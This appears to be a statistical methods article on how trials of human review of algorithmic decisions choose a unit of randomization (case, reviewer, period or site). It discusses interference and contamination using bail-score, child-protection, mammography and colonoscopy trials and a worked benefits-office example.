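# Choosing the Unit of Randomization in Trials of Human Review of Algorithms

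## Human-review trials and the units they can randomize

In human review of an algorithm, a computer program scores or decides individual cases, and a person checks the result or makes the final decision after seeing it. Some judges set bail this way, some radiologists read scans with the help of software, and a benefits agency can handle claims similarly. Organizations adopt human review largely because they hope a person will catch the program's mistakes. A reviewer can correct an error, but can also accept it or overrule a correct answer.

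A randomized trial is the most direct way to find out which of these happens. Researchers set up two or more conditions, called *arms*, randomly assign units to them, and compare the results. Because assignment is random, the arms start out alike on average, so any difference in results comes from either the form of review or chance.

The *unit of randomization* is whatever a trial assigns to its arms by chance. A benefits agency could randomize claims, caseworkers, weeks or offices. Randomizing claims is convenient because software can easily hide the score on half the files, but the choice of unit also affects what the trial estimates and how many cases it needs, and it can determine whether the two arms stay separate.

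### Case, reviewer, period, site

A *case* is one item to decide, such as a benefit claim, a bail hearing or an X-ray. Researchers who randomize cases assign each one to an arm separately. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge at bail hearings received a risk assessment of the arrested person in some cases and not in others. The judge received the assessment in even-numbered cases, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025).

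A *reviewer* is the person who checks or decides a case with an algorithm involved. Randomizing reviewers puts all of one person's cases in the same arm. A *period* is a block of time, such as a shift, a day or a week, during which everyone concerned works under one arm. A *site* is a whole workplace, such as an office, a courthouse or a hospital. Each reviewer, period or site includes many cases, and statisticians call a group of cases that share one assignment a *cluster*.

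Trials of human review most often randomize the reviewers. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 trials from 2023 to mid-2026 in which people made repeated decisions with an algorithm's help. The researchers randomized the decision-maker in 189 trials (69.0%), the single decision in 52 (19.0%), and a group of decision-makers in 11 (4.0%). Another 21 compared people before and after they got help, with no randomization. Six of the 52 single-decision trials assigned decisions to conditions in blocks, and this report counts such a trial as a period trial if the block is a day. These shares are approximate, because an AI search tool did the first pass and Wang, checking by hand, changed the recorded unit 64 times. Three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written vignettes. A researcher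 who recruits volunteers for an afternoon can easily randomize people, but the choice of unit is harder for an agency with a dozen trained caseworkers.

### Randomizing one thing, measuring another

Researchers can randomize one unit and measure the outcome on another. Wang and Baiocchi give the example of a hospital alert that is shown to physicians but evaluated by whether patients do better. The alert affects patients only through the physician's decision. If patients do no better, the alert may still contain good information but present it to the physician in an unhelpful form.

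A child-protection trial in Colorado randomized households, gave teams of social workers access to a risk score, and measured outcomes for individual children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a county where teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random half or so of the households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that ranked each child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. The outcome was hospital visits among 4,681 children, and injury admissions were 21% lower among those whose teams had access to the score. The household is the case here because the team makes one decision for everyone in the home. The researchers calculated margins of error by household rather than by child because siblings share an assignment and so are not independent pieces of evidence.

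In Grimon and Mills's trial, a household that was reported again stayed in the same arm. They contrast this with a trial in another agency, where Fitzpatrick and colleagues randomized by day and team. There, a family was randomized again each time it was reported, so families reported more often were more likely to have been exposed to the algorithm at least once. As a result, outcomes that build up over months, such as hospital visits, can't be attributed to a single arm. This is much less of a problem for outcomes that are complete the same morning, such as the length of the team's discussion.

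### Two kinds of trial

Trials of human review come in two kinds, and the kind affects how much the unit matters.

A *review-versus-automation* trial sends some cases to people and lets the machine decide the rest alone. The largest example is *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021), which followed a large American auto lender that sent each loan application, with 50% probability, to either an automated system or human underwriters. The trial covered about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships and produced some 140,000 loans. Loans approved by the automated system earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 1.6 percentage points less often. The underwriters assessed applications themselves rather than checking the machine's answers, so the trial bears on human review only indirectly, but its structure is still relevant. Reviewers in such a trial work in only one arm, because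 the other has no reviewers, so nothing they learn from seeing the machine's answers can carry over to the other arm. One arm can still affect the other through workload, since reviewers who lose half their cases to the machine have shorter queues than they would if people handled everything.

Trials with an algorithm-only arm are hard to run where the stakes are high. Grimon and Mills write that such an arm was legally and practically infeasible in child protection. The Dane County trial also had no algorithm-only arm, although Ben-Michael and colleagues note that a trial could include one. They instead calculated bounds on how the algorithm would have performed alone. In breast-cancer screening, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* finds good support for AI as a second reader, but not yet the evidence needed to treat it as a replacement for the radiologist.

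The alternative is a *review-versus-review* trial, in which a person decides every case but the manner of review varies. Researchers can run one even where the law requires a human decision, which probably explains much of the design's popularity. All 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's collection are of this kind, because it includes only trials in which a human had the final say. Often reviewers see the algorithm's output in only one arm, as in Dane County, where the judge agreed with the algorithm's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but the rate of wrong classifications did not improve. Other designs vary the algorithmic input that reviewers receive. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) randomly paired reviewers with algorithmic input across 19,545 applications to a selective American university to learn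 whether arbitrary choices in building a model affect human decisions.

In a review-versus-review trial, the same person may well handle both arms. In Dane County, the extreme case, a single judge made all the decisions, those with the score and those without it. In Colorado, a pool of about 170 workers handled households in both arms and knew that the score would be available for some families and not for others. One reviewer handles both arms when researchers randomize cases or periods, but not when they randomize reviewers or sites with separate staff.

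### A benefits office

The running example is an invented benefits office with 20 reviewers, who each decide 10 claims a day, for a total of 20,000 claims over 100 working days. An algorithm proposes a decision on every claim, a reviewer makes the final one, and an audit later establishes which final decisions were wrong.

The office wants to compare two forms of review. In the *algorithm-first* arm, its current practice, the reviewer sees the algorithm's decision before deciding. In the *own-decision-first* arm, the reviewer records a decision, then sees the algorithm's and may change their mind. There is good reason to expect a difference. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) models combined human and machine judgment with an "anchor weight", a pull toward the machine's recommendation that applies only to people who see it before they judge. Recording a decision first also lets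 the researcher see every change of mind, as *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) explains in describing its own experiment. If a reviewer sees the algorithm's answer first and then gives the same answer, the researcher can't tell whether the algorithm had any influence.

Suppose that algorithm-first review leaves 10% of final decisions wrong when the whole office works that way, and that own-decision-first review leaves 8% wrong when the whole office works that way. Over 20,000 claims, that is 2,000 wrong decisions against 1,600. The office does not know these figures, and it runs a trial to learn the difference between them. What it has available to randomize looks like this:

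| Unit | Number in the office | Cases in each |
|---|---|---|
| Case | 20,000 | 1 |
| Reviewer | 20 | 1,000 |
| Day | 100 | 200 |
| Week of five days | 20 | 1,000 |
| Site | 1 | 20,000 |

The office is one site, so a trial that randomizes sites would have to recruit others.

### No interference, and the full-rollout effect

The simplest analysis of any such trial subtracts the error rate among the algorithm-first claims from the error rate among the own-decision-first claims and reports the difference as the effect. When researchers have randomized claims one by one, this is correct only if each claim's arm has no effect on the outcome of any other claim.

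To put it in symbols, number the cases $i = 1, \dots, n$, with $n = 20{,}000$. Let $z_i = 1$ if case $i$ goes to own-decision-first review and $z_i = 0$ if it goes to algorithm-first review, and let $\mathbf{z} = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ be the complete list of assignments for the trial. Write $Y_i(\mathbf{z})$ for the outcome that case $i$ would have under that list: 1 if the final decision would be wrong, 0 if it would be right. The *no-interference assumption* is then

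$$Y_i(\mathbf{z}) = Y_i(\mathbf{z}') \quad \text{whenever } z_i = z'_i .$$

We assume that the outcome of claim $i$ does not depend on the assignments of the other 19,999 claims. Each claim then has only two possible outcomes, $Y_i(1)$ and $Y_i(0)$, rather than a potentially different one under each of the $2^{20{,}000}$ possible lists of assignments. Statisticians usually treat this assumption as part of a larger condition called the *stable unit treatment value assumption*, or SUTVA.

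For the Dane County judge, Ben-Michael and colleagues write, the assumption means that the assignments of earlier cases must not influence the decision on the present one. To make this more credible, they analyzed only first arrests. That presumably guards against a judge who remembers a person's score from a previous hearing. It does not address a judge whose general attitude to scores shifts over months of seeing them, and Raji and Liu doubt the assumption on this point. They argue that people like to be consistent, so a judge who sees the score in only some cases may ignore it in all of them, or may infer patterns from it and apply them to cases without a score. In their model, the assignments of other cases affect what happens to a defendant only through the judge's decision.

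The assumption fails when there is *interference*, meaning that one case's assignment changes the decision on another case. *Contamination* is interference in which something from one arm, such as a habit or a piece of knowledge, reaches cases in the other arm.

What a policy-maker usually wants to know does not depend on the assumption. The office will eventually choose one form of review for all its claims, and it needs the difference between treating every case and treating none. This is the *full-rollout effect*:

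$$\tau = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[\, Y_i(1, 1, \dots, 1) - Y_i(0, 0, \dots, 0) \,\bigr].$$

In the benefits office $\tau = 0.08 - 0.10 = -0.02$, a fall of two percentage points. Wang and Baiocchi define the same quantity for each moment in a trial and call it the global treatment effect. They observe that it is often the implicit target of trials that don't state one. Raji and Liu use the term "average effect under total treatment" and apply it to decisions.

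No trial can observe the full-rollout effect directly, because the office cannot give all 20,000 claims both forms of review. A case-level trial does not give either form to all of them. Without interference, $Y_i(1, \dots, 1) = Y_i(1)$, so the claims assigned to own-decision-first review are a fair sample of what full rollout would bring. With interference, the trial compares two groups of claims in an office that runs both systems at once, which nobody intends to do permanently. Suppose the habit of thinking first spread to the algorithm-first claims and lowered their error rate from 10% to 9%, while the rate for own-decision-first claims was 8%. The measured gain would be one percentage point, although full rollout would reduce the error rate by two.

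### When a unit is clean

Interference does not rule out a sound trial. It rules out some units. Suppose cases influence each other, but only within groups, and let $g(i)$ be the group that contains case $i$. The group is a *clean* unit if

$$Y_i(\mathbf{z}) = Y_i(\mathbf{z}') \quad \text{whenever } \mathbf{z} \text{ and } \mathbf{z}' \text{ agree on every case in } g(i).$$

If the researchers assign each whole group to one arm, every claim in a group assigned to own-decision-first review has a 1, just as it would under full rollout. The two lists agree on the whole group, so each claim in it has the same outcome under both, whatever the rest of the office is doing. The same holds for groups assigned to algorithm-first review, so comparing the two sets of groups recovers the full-rollout effect, however strongly the cases within a group affect each other. Wang and Baiocchi rely on this condition,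 under the name of partial interference, with the reviewer as the group. Under this condition, a reviewer's decisions may depend on the assignments of all that reviewer's own cases but not on the assignments of a colleague's cases.

Each unit of randomization contains some influences and lets others spread between arms. Randomizing by reviewer contains memory and habit. A caseworker who has come to distrust the algorithm takes that distrust to the next claim, but this does not distort the comparison if all of that caseworker's claims are in one arm. Randomizing by period contains whatever the reviewers on duty have in common that day, such as the backlog, but not memory, which lasts from one day to the next. Randomizing by site contains the effects of colleagues talking to each other and of customs set by a supervisor. Wang and Baiocchi give two ways in which clinicians can affect each other.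 They shape each other's opinion of a tool, and they compete for scarce resources such as intensive-care beds. In either situation, Wang and Baiocchi advise, researchers may need to randomize whole groups or sites so that each operates independently of the others.

Randomizing households in the Colorado trial contained one influence but not another. Grimon and Mills fixed each household's arm for the length of the trial, so a family's history with the score stayed within the unit. The workers' experience of the score could carry over between arms, because the same people discussed both kinds of household. Randomizing workers would not have been a simple remedy, since the teams changed from day to day and made each decision in a group discussion. The next larger unit would have been something like a whole agency, and the researchers had only one. The benefits office has the same problem, with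 20,000 claims to randomize but only 20 reviewers at a single site.

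## Randomizing individual cases

In a benefits office that randomizes individual claims, the case-management software can run nearly the whole trial. The software passes each claim to a reviewer as usual, then randomly assigns the claim to one of two arms. Depending on the arm, it shows the algorithm's decision either immediately or only after the reviewer has recorded one. Months later, auditors who don't know each claim's arm check the final decisions, and the office compares the two arms' error rates.

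Assigning each claim to a reviewer before drawing its arm prevents reviewers from choosing claims by arm. If they took claims from a shared queue that displayed the arm, those who found it tedious to record a decision first could leave the claims that required this to colleagues. The arms would then differ in who reviewed the claims as well as in how they were reviewed.

### What the draw balances

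Each of the 20 reviewers decides 1,000 claims. Each claim has an even chance of being assigned to either arm, so about 500 of a reviewer's claims fall in each, and the split will rarely be more uneven than 470 to 530. A careless reviewer therefore adds nearly equal numbers of mistakes to both arms, and the carelessness cancels out of the comparison. Differences between days cancel out in the same way. If the heating fails one day and everyone works badly, about 100 of that day's 200 claims are in each arm.

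The draw also balances the claims themselves. If 3,000 of the 20,000 claims are unusually difficult, each arm will very likely get between 1,450 and 1,550 of them, even though the software can't identify them. For known characteristics, such as which reviewer handles the claim, the office can ensure an exact balance by randomizing each reviewer's claims separately, with 500 going to each arm. Because each claim counts as a separate piece of evidence, randomizing cases usually requires fewer cases than randomizing larger units.

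Balance over time mattered in the Dane County bail trial because the county changed how it handled arrested people while the trial ran. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes some of these changes. About a month in, the county stopped requiring drug tests of every defendant it released. About a year in, it began sending mandatory text-message reminders of court dates to people under pretrial supervision. Reminders could easily reduce missed hearings, so a comparison of the years before and after the county introduced the score would have attributed some of their effect to the score. In the trial, people in both arms whose hearings fell in the same week were subject to the same rules.

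### Bail hearings in Dane County

The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which rates an arrested person's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and flags some people for a raised risk of violence. A local framework turned these ratings into a recommendation. The judge, called a commissioner in this county, then chose between a *signature bond*, which releases the person without payment, and cash bail.

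A clerk gave each new case the next number in sequence. If the number was even, court staff printed the scores and the recommendation for the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. If it was odd, the software blocked printing. The court clerk usually read the number aloud at the start of the hearing, so everyone there knew whether to expect a printout and could ask for one if it was missing.

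Greiner and colleagues had practical reasons for such a plain rule. Officials often learned who would appear that afternoon only moments beforehand, and any confusion could keep someone in jail longer. The researchers also had no affordable way to check that each case got its assigned treatment. Because everyone in the courtroom could apply the rule, the staff served as monitors.

The researchers also had to decide what counted as a case. Some people came back after a new arrest, and the researchers could either randomize each arrest or keep a person in one arm throughout, as the Colorado child-protection researchers did with households. They randomized each arrest because the score's developers had built it from data on separate hearings, and because outcomes are easier to assign to a hearing (whatever happens before that case closes) than to a person with several cases. But this meant one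 person could have open cases in both arms at once, and a commissioner who remembered the earlier printout could guess what the missing one would have contained. In three trials in another state, the same research group instead assigned each person to an arm by whether their identification number was odd or even.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first twelve months. They kept only each person's first hearing, which left 1,891 cases, and the commissioner's decisions were nearly identical in the two arms:

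| Decision | Score shown | Score not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 705 | 705 |
| Cash bail up to $1,000 | 130 | 132 |
| Cash bail above $1,000 | 113 | 106 |
| All cases | 948 | 943 |

Totals like these can hide changes in opposite directions. The recommendation was lenient for some people and strict for others, so a commissioner who followed it a little more often in both groups could end up with the same number of signature bonds. Greiner and colleagues found some evidence of this in the same year's data, where the printout made cash bail slightly less likely for people it rated as low risk and slightly more likely for people it rated as high risk.

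The most complete results of the trial are in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a January 2024 report by Danser, Greiner and colleagues that covers all thirty months of randomization, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The most recent article, which Ben-Michael and colleagues published in September 2025, uses a slightly updated version of the interim data. The 2024 report confirms that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58% when the commissioner did not. Most of the difference was people who got cash bail of $500 or less instead.

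The score had no detectable effect on later outcomes. Of the people in the score arm, 28% were arrested for a new crime before their case closed, against 27% in the other arm. Missed court dates, days in jail and the researchers' measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score may have been poor at telling risky people from safe ones in this county, since people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail itself may also have had little effect, because they estimate that only about 5% of arrested people behave differently depending on the kind of bail they get. If so, even a large shift in the commissioner's decisions would have barely changed the crime figures.

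### One radiologist or two

The largest case-randomized trial of human review with health outcomes so far is probably the Swedish MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's AI arm, a program scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on the higher-scoring scans. Radiologists first read the scan without the marks and then turned them on, which resembles own-decision-first review. However, they could see the overall score in their worklist from the start, so they never read a scan without some information from the program.

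*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial of 105,934 women. After staff had taken each woman's mammogram, the hospital's image archive used a random-number generator to assign her to the AI arm or the standard arm. Radiologists found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women in the AI arm and 5.0 in the standard arm, and did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI arm. The rate of false alarms was about the same in both.

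The same 16 radiologists read both arms at one unit in Malmö. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that before each reading session, the radiologist rolled a six-sided die and worked on the standard arm after a 1, 2 or 3 and on the AI arm after a 4, 5 or 6.

The die was necessary because randomizing the women determined which list a scan joined but not who would read it. Without the die, a radiologist who liked the program could have spent every session on the AI list. The researchers therefore had to randomize both women to arms and radiologists' sessions to lists to get the balance of reviewers that the benefits office gets from a single draw.

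The two arms were not perfectly balanced. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and one of the 16 had less. The radiologists also rolled the die themselves, so the method relied on their honesty. A fair die would send radiologists to each list equally often, but the standard arm had 64% of all readings (109,692 against 61,248). Either radiologists read fewer scans per AI session, or they sometimes chose the longer list regardless of the die. Neither seems likely to explain a 29% difference in cancers found.

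Some women's scans were read under the other arm's procedure. In the AI arm, 342 scans went through standard reading because the software failed. When a woman returned for a new image because the first was blurred, the archive randomized the new image separately, which moved 26 women out of the AI arm's procedure and 30 into it. The researchers counted every woman in her original arm, which is called *intention to treat*. If they had dropped or moved the women whose scans the software couldn't process, the arms would no longer have been a random split, because those scans may be unusual in other ways too. Fewer than 1% of women were affected, so the choice makes little difference to the result here.

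Finding more cancers is good only if they are cancers that matter, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, those that come to light between one screening and the next. The final results, published in January 2026, give 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the standard arm, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's preset goal of showing that AI support led to at most 20% more interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the result as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval is also compatible with a modest increase, and the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the fall was not significant. On this measure, one reader with the program did about as well as two without it, but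 it is still unclear whether one did better.

### Who could predict or steer the assignment

Random assignment protects a comparison only if nobody can act on a case's arm before the case is in the trial. Keeping the next assignment unknown is called *allocation concealment*. It differs from masking, which keeps the arm unknown after assignment. Trials of human review can rarely mask the reviewer, who can see whether there is a score on the screen, but they can nearly always conceal the next assignment. In MASAI, the radiologists knew which arm they were reading. But the 172 women who declined to take part did so at the screening visit, before the archive had assigned them to an arm, so the arm can't have influenced who stayed in.

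In the benefits office, steering could make one form of review look better even if both were equally good. Suppose that under either form, one claim in five is hard and goes wrong 30% of the time, and the rest go wrong 5% of the time, for an overall error rate of 10%. Each arm should have 2,000 hard claims and 8,000 easy ones. But suppose staff can foresee which arm a claim will enter, and they move one in ten of the hard own-decision-first claims into the algorithm-first arm, perhaps because they expect the algorithm to help. The own-decision-first arm then has 1,800 hard claims out of 9,800, and 9.6% of its decisions are wrong. The algorithm-first arm has 2,200 hard claims out of 10,200, and 10.4% are wrong. The office would see an error rate 0.8 percentage points lower in the own-decision-first arm, though the form of review made no difference. A check on the balance of the arms would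 reveal the problem only if the office had recorded which claims were hard.

Allocation by case number, as in Dane County, carries some of this risk, since whoever knows the next number knows the next arm. Imai and colleagues write that only the clerk who assigned the numbers knew which were pending, so prosecutors could not time a filing to get or avoid a printout. Greiner and colleagues asked county officials, and none could think of a way to manipulate the number. The two arms also had similar background characteristics. The rule was therefore probably as good as random in that courthouse, but that depended on how the clerk's office worked. Allocating by odd and even case numbers would be a poor choice in a benefits office where caseworkers open their own files and see the number as they do so. Allocating by a claimant's date of birth is worse in one respect, because everyone who handles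 the file can read the arm from it, although it keeps a returning claimant in the same arm.

Allocation by calendar is even easier to predict. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at four Danish centres in which a program highlighted possible growths on the screen while an endoscopist examined the bowel. Each centre alternated between two weeks with the program and two weeks without it until the trial had enough patients, and the centres started about a week apart. The researchers call the trial quasi-randomized. It is a period trial, because they assigned two-week periods at each centre, but they used a fixed timetable instead of assigning the periods at random. Anyone who booked appointments could have known weeks ahead which arm a patient would be in.

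Among 795 patients, endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 59.1% of those seen in the program's weeks and 46.6% of those seen in the other weeks. The two groups were alike on most characteristics but differed in their reasons for referral, although the researchers had assumed the groups would be alike because the referral rules never changed. Doctors had referred 17.0% of patients in the program's weeks for suspected cancer, compared with 27.3% in the other weeks, and 22.3% compared with 14.2% for a check after earlier polyps. If patients had been randomized individually, a gap as large as the one in suspected cancer would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand trials. The researchers compared a couple of dozen characteristics, which makes a large gap in at least one of them more likely, but a gap this size would still be unlikely.

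There is no evidence that anyone steered patients. A cluster of cancer referrals in a few weeks could have produced the same gap, and randomizing whole fortnights evens out such clusters more slowly than randomizing individual patients would. Either way, the difference in referrals could have inflated the result, since people who have had polyps before are plausibly more likely to have another. The best reassurance comes from the 320 patients in the national screening programme, who all came because of a positive stool test and were split evenly between the arms. Endoscopists found adenomas in 74.4% of them with the program and 58.1% without. The program probably helped, but the timetable makes it hard to say by exactly how much. The researchers also excluded patients in whom the endoscopist suspected cancer during the examination, and that endoscopist knew whether the program was running.

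A computer draw at the moment a case enters the trial costs almost nothing and avoids the problem. Dane County had a reason not to use one, because the people in the courtroom could verify a number they had all just heard, but that reason doesn't apply to an office with case-management software.

### An effect measured in a mixed workload

Concealment and balance make the two arms comparable with each other, but each reviewer still works in both. When researchers randomize cases, a reviewer's *exposure share*, the fraction of his or her cases that are in the treatment arm, is typically about one half. Writing $\mathbf{Z}_{-i}$ for the randomly drawn arms of all the other cases, the trial estimates

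$$\tau_{\text{mixed}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} E\bigl[\, Y_i(1, \mathbf{Z}_{-i}) - Y_i(0, \mathbf{Z}_{-i}) \,\bigr].$$

This is the average effect of moving one claim from algorithm-first to own-decision-first review while about half of the other claims stay in each arm. The full-rollout effect $\tau$ is the effect of moving all the claims at once.

When claims influence one another, the effect measured in the trial can be smaller or larger than the effect of full rollout. If reviewers carry the habit of thinking first over to algorithm-first claims, the trial understates the benefit. But reviewers who alternate between the two forms of review might also come to treat algorithm-first claims as the quick ones and give them less care than they would if every claim were handled that way. Errors in that arm might then rise from 10% to 11%, and the trial would show a gain of three percentage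 points when full rollout would bring two.

Changes in workload can also affect both arms. In MASAI, only half of the women were in the AI arm, so the whole unit did roughly 22% fewer readings than it would have with two readers for every scan. Full rollout would cut readings by about 44%. If radiologists read better when they are less tired, or worse when they get less practice, both arms experienced about half of that change, and comparing them could not detect it.

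In Dane County, cases with and without the score were mixed more finely, with odd and even case numbers coming up in the same afternoon. One commissioner heard the great majority of the cases, and he told the researchers that as he grew familiar with the score, he became better at guessing it when he had no printout. Ben-Michael and colleagues point to first-year data that are consistent with no spillover between cases, although Raji and Liu doubt that assumption. If the commissioner's guesses were at all accurate, the control arm consisted of decisions by someone who had partly learned the score, and the trial did not include the true alternative, a commissioner who had never seen one.

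The county itself was choosing whether to print scores for everyone or for no one. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the score for every eligible defendant in custody from January 3, 2020. The final results came out four years later.

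## Contamination when one reviewer handles both arms

If the Dane County commissioner acted on his guesses about missing scores, the score affected decisions in the control arm. The treatment arm can be distorted too, because a judge who gets the score in half of all cases may give it less or more weight than a judge who gets it every time. Decisions made with the score would then differ from those made under full rollout.

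Both problems come from one reviewer's memory. Learning the algorithm's pattern changes the reviewer's decisions on cases where the algorithm is hidden, while mixed exposure changes how far the reviewer relies on the algorithm, which changes decisions on cases where it is shown. Wang and Baiocchi define a quantity for each problem. The *skilling effect* is the effect of past help from an algorithm on a decision made without it, and the *habituation effect* is the effect of past help on a decision made with it.

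### Learning the algorithm's pattern

Some algorithms are easy to learn. The Public Safety Assessment is a weighted sum of nine factors drawn from the person's criminal history and age. According to Imai and colleagues, the printout included that history and age next to the scores and the recommendation, so each printout was a worked example of the rule. The commissioner saw hundreds of them in the first year. A radiologist probably learns much less from a program that reads mammograms, since nobody can reproduce its calculation by looking at the scan.

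A simple formula describes what learning does to the trial. Let $Y_0$ be the average outcome when reviewers have never worked with the algorithm, and let $\tau$ be the full-rollout effect. Suppose that cases in the treatment arm get the whole effect, and that a fraction $c$ of it leaks into the control arm. The trial then estimates

$$(Y_0 + \tau) - (Y_0 + c\,\tau) = (1 - c)\,\tau .$$

The same arithmetic applies to any habit that reviewers carry from one arm to the other. In the benefits office, the error rates under full rollout are 10% and 8%. The table shows what a case-level trial there would find if reviewers carried part of the habit of thinking first into the algorithm-first claims.

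| Fraction leaking, $c$ | Error rate, algorithm-first | Error rate, own-decision-first | Measured gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.8% | 8% | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 9.5% | 8% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 8% | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 11.0% | 8% | 3.0 |

In the last row, $c$ is negative because reviewers rush the algorithm-first claims, and the trial exaggerates the gain.

Habits can also carry over from the control arm to the treatment arm. A reviewer who is used to relying on the algorithm may record a careless first decision on own-decision-first claims, knowing that the algorithm's answer is about to appear. If this removes a fraction $d$ of the treatment effect, the trial estimates $(1 - c - d)\,\tau$. With $c = 0.25$ and $d = 0.25$, the office would measure a gain of one point instead of two.

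The office can't estimate $c$ from the trial alone. It observes only one error rate per arm, so a measured gain of one point could reflect a true effect of one point with no leakage, or a true effect of two points with $c = 0.5$. It needs an outside reference for $Y_0$, such as the error rate from before the trial or the rate among reviewers who took no part. The earlier rate is easy to get but unreliable, because other things change over time, as the drug tests and text reminders did in Dane County.

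Leakage of this kind can't create an effect where none exists, since $(1-c)\,\tau$ is zero whenever $\tau$ is. A clear difference between the arms is therefore evidence of a real effect, even if the estimate of its size is wrong. A null result is harder to interpret, because the algorithm may have no effect or $c$ may be close to 1.

What reviewers learn about the algorithm belongs in the comparison, and is not contamination, if they would also learn it under full rollout of either arm. In the benefits office, reviewers see the algorithm's decision on every claim, either before or after deciding, so they would learn its tendencies under either form of review. In Dane County, the alternative was to have no score at all, so what the commissioner learned from the printouts was contamination.

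### Reliance that depends on exposure

Raji and Liu model the other problem, in which exposure changes how the reviewer responds to the algorithm when it is shown. They write about judges' detention decisions, but the model applies to any yes-or-no decision.

For case $i$, let $h_i$ be the decision the judge would make without the score, with 1 for detaining and 0 for releasing, and let $r_i$ be the decision the algorithm recommends. If the score is hidden, or if it is shown and $r_i = h_i$, the judge decides $h_i$. If it is shown and $r_i \neq h_i$, the judge switches to $r_i$ with probability $J_i$ and otherwise stays with $h_i$. Raji and Liu call $J_i$ the judge's *responsiveness*.

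Earlier economic research, they write, mostly treated responsiveness as a fixed trait of each judge. In their model it depends on what the judge has seen so far, in one of three ways. In the *treatment exposure* version, responsiveness rises with the share of past cases in which the judge saw the score:

$$J_{i+1} = b + a \cdot \frac{1}{i}\sum_{m=1}^{i} z_m .$$

Here $z_m$ is 1 if the judge saw the score in case $m$, $b$ is the judge's baseline responsiveness, and $a$ measures how strongly exposure matters. Raji and Liu allow any function of the exposure share but use a straight line in their calculations. The line slopes upward because they argue that judges like to be consistent.

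In the *capacity constraint* version, responsiveness falls as the judge sees more high-risk flags, because a courtroom or a hospital ward can act on only so many warnings. With $f_m = 1$ if the algorithm flagged case $m$ as high risk,

$$J_{i+1} = b - a \cdot \frac{1}{i}\sum_{m=1}^{i} z_m f_m .$$

In the *low trust* version, responsiveness falls as the judge sees the algorithm make mistakes. With $e_m = 1$ if the prediction in case $m$ turned out wrong,

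$$J_{i+1} = b - a \cdot \frac{1}{i}\sum_{m=1}^{i} z_m e_m .$$

Raji and Liu relate this last version to alert fatigue among clinicians, who may stop heeding sepsis warnings after a few bad ones. They accept that this version doesn't fit bail well because it needs quick feedback. A judge may not learn for months whether a released person was arrested again, and never learns what a detained person would have done.

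They prove that the no-interference assumption fails in all these versions, as long as the judge and the algorithm sometimes disagree. If one judge has seen the score in every earlier case and another has seen it in none, they have different probabilities of following it in the next case, even when both are shown the score and so have the same assignment for that case.

### The same cases, randomized two ways

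Comparing two trials gives the size of the distortion. In both, two identical judges each hear half the cases, and half of all cases have the score. In the case-level trial, each judge sees the score in a random half of their cases. In the reviewer-level trial, one judge sees it in every case and the other never does.

Let $\rho$ be the average of $r_i - h_i$, the difference between how often the algorithm recommends detention and how often a judge working alone would detain. If the algorithm recommends detention in 60% of cases and the judge alone would detain in 10%, then $\rho = 0.5$. Showing the score changes the probability of detention in case $i$ by $J_i (r_i - h_i)$, where $J_i$ is the judge's responsiveness. Because $J_i$ depends only on earlier cases, and the cases arrive in no particular order, the average change is $\rho$ times the average responsiveness.

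In the case-level trial, each judge's past exposure share is one half on average, so responsiveness averages $b + a/2$ and the trial estimates

$$\rho\,\Bigl(b + \frac{a}{2}\Bigr).$$

In the reviewer-level trial, the judge who always sees the score has an exposure share of 1 and responsiveness $b + a$. The other judge always decides $h_i$. The trial estimates

$$\rho\,(b + a),$$

which is also the full-rollout effect in this model. The gap between the two estimates is

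$$\rho\,(b + a) - \rho\,\Bigl(b + \frac{a}{2}\Bigr) = \frac{a\rho}{2}.$$

Let $b = 0.3$ and $a = 0.4$. In the case-level trial, responsiveness is $0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$ and the estimated effect is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. In the reviewer-level trial, responsiveness is 0.7 and the effect is 0.35. The score would raise detention from 10% to 45% under full rollout, but the case-level estimate implies a rise to only 35%.

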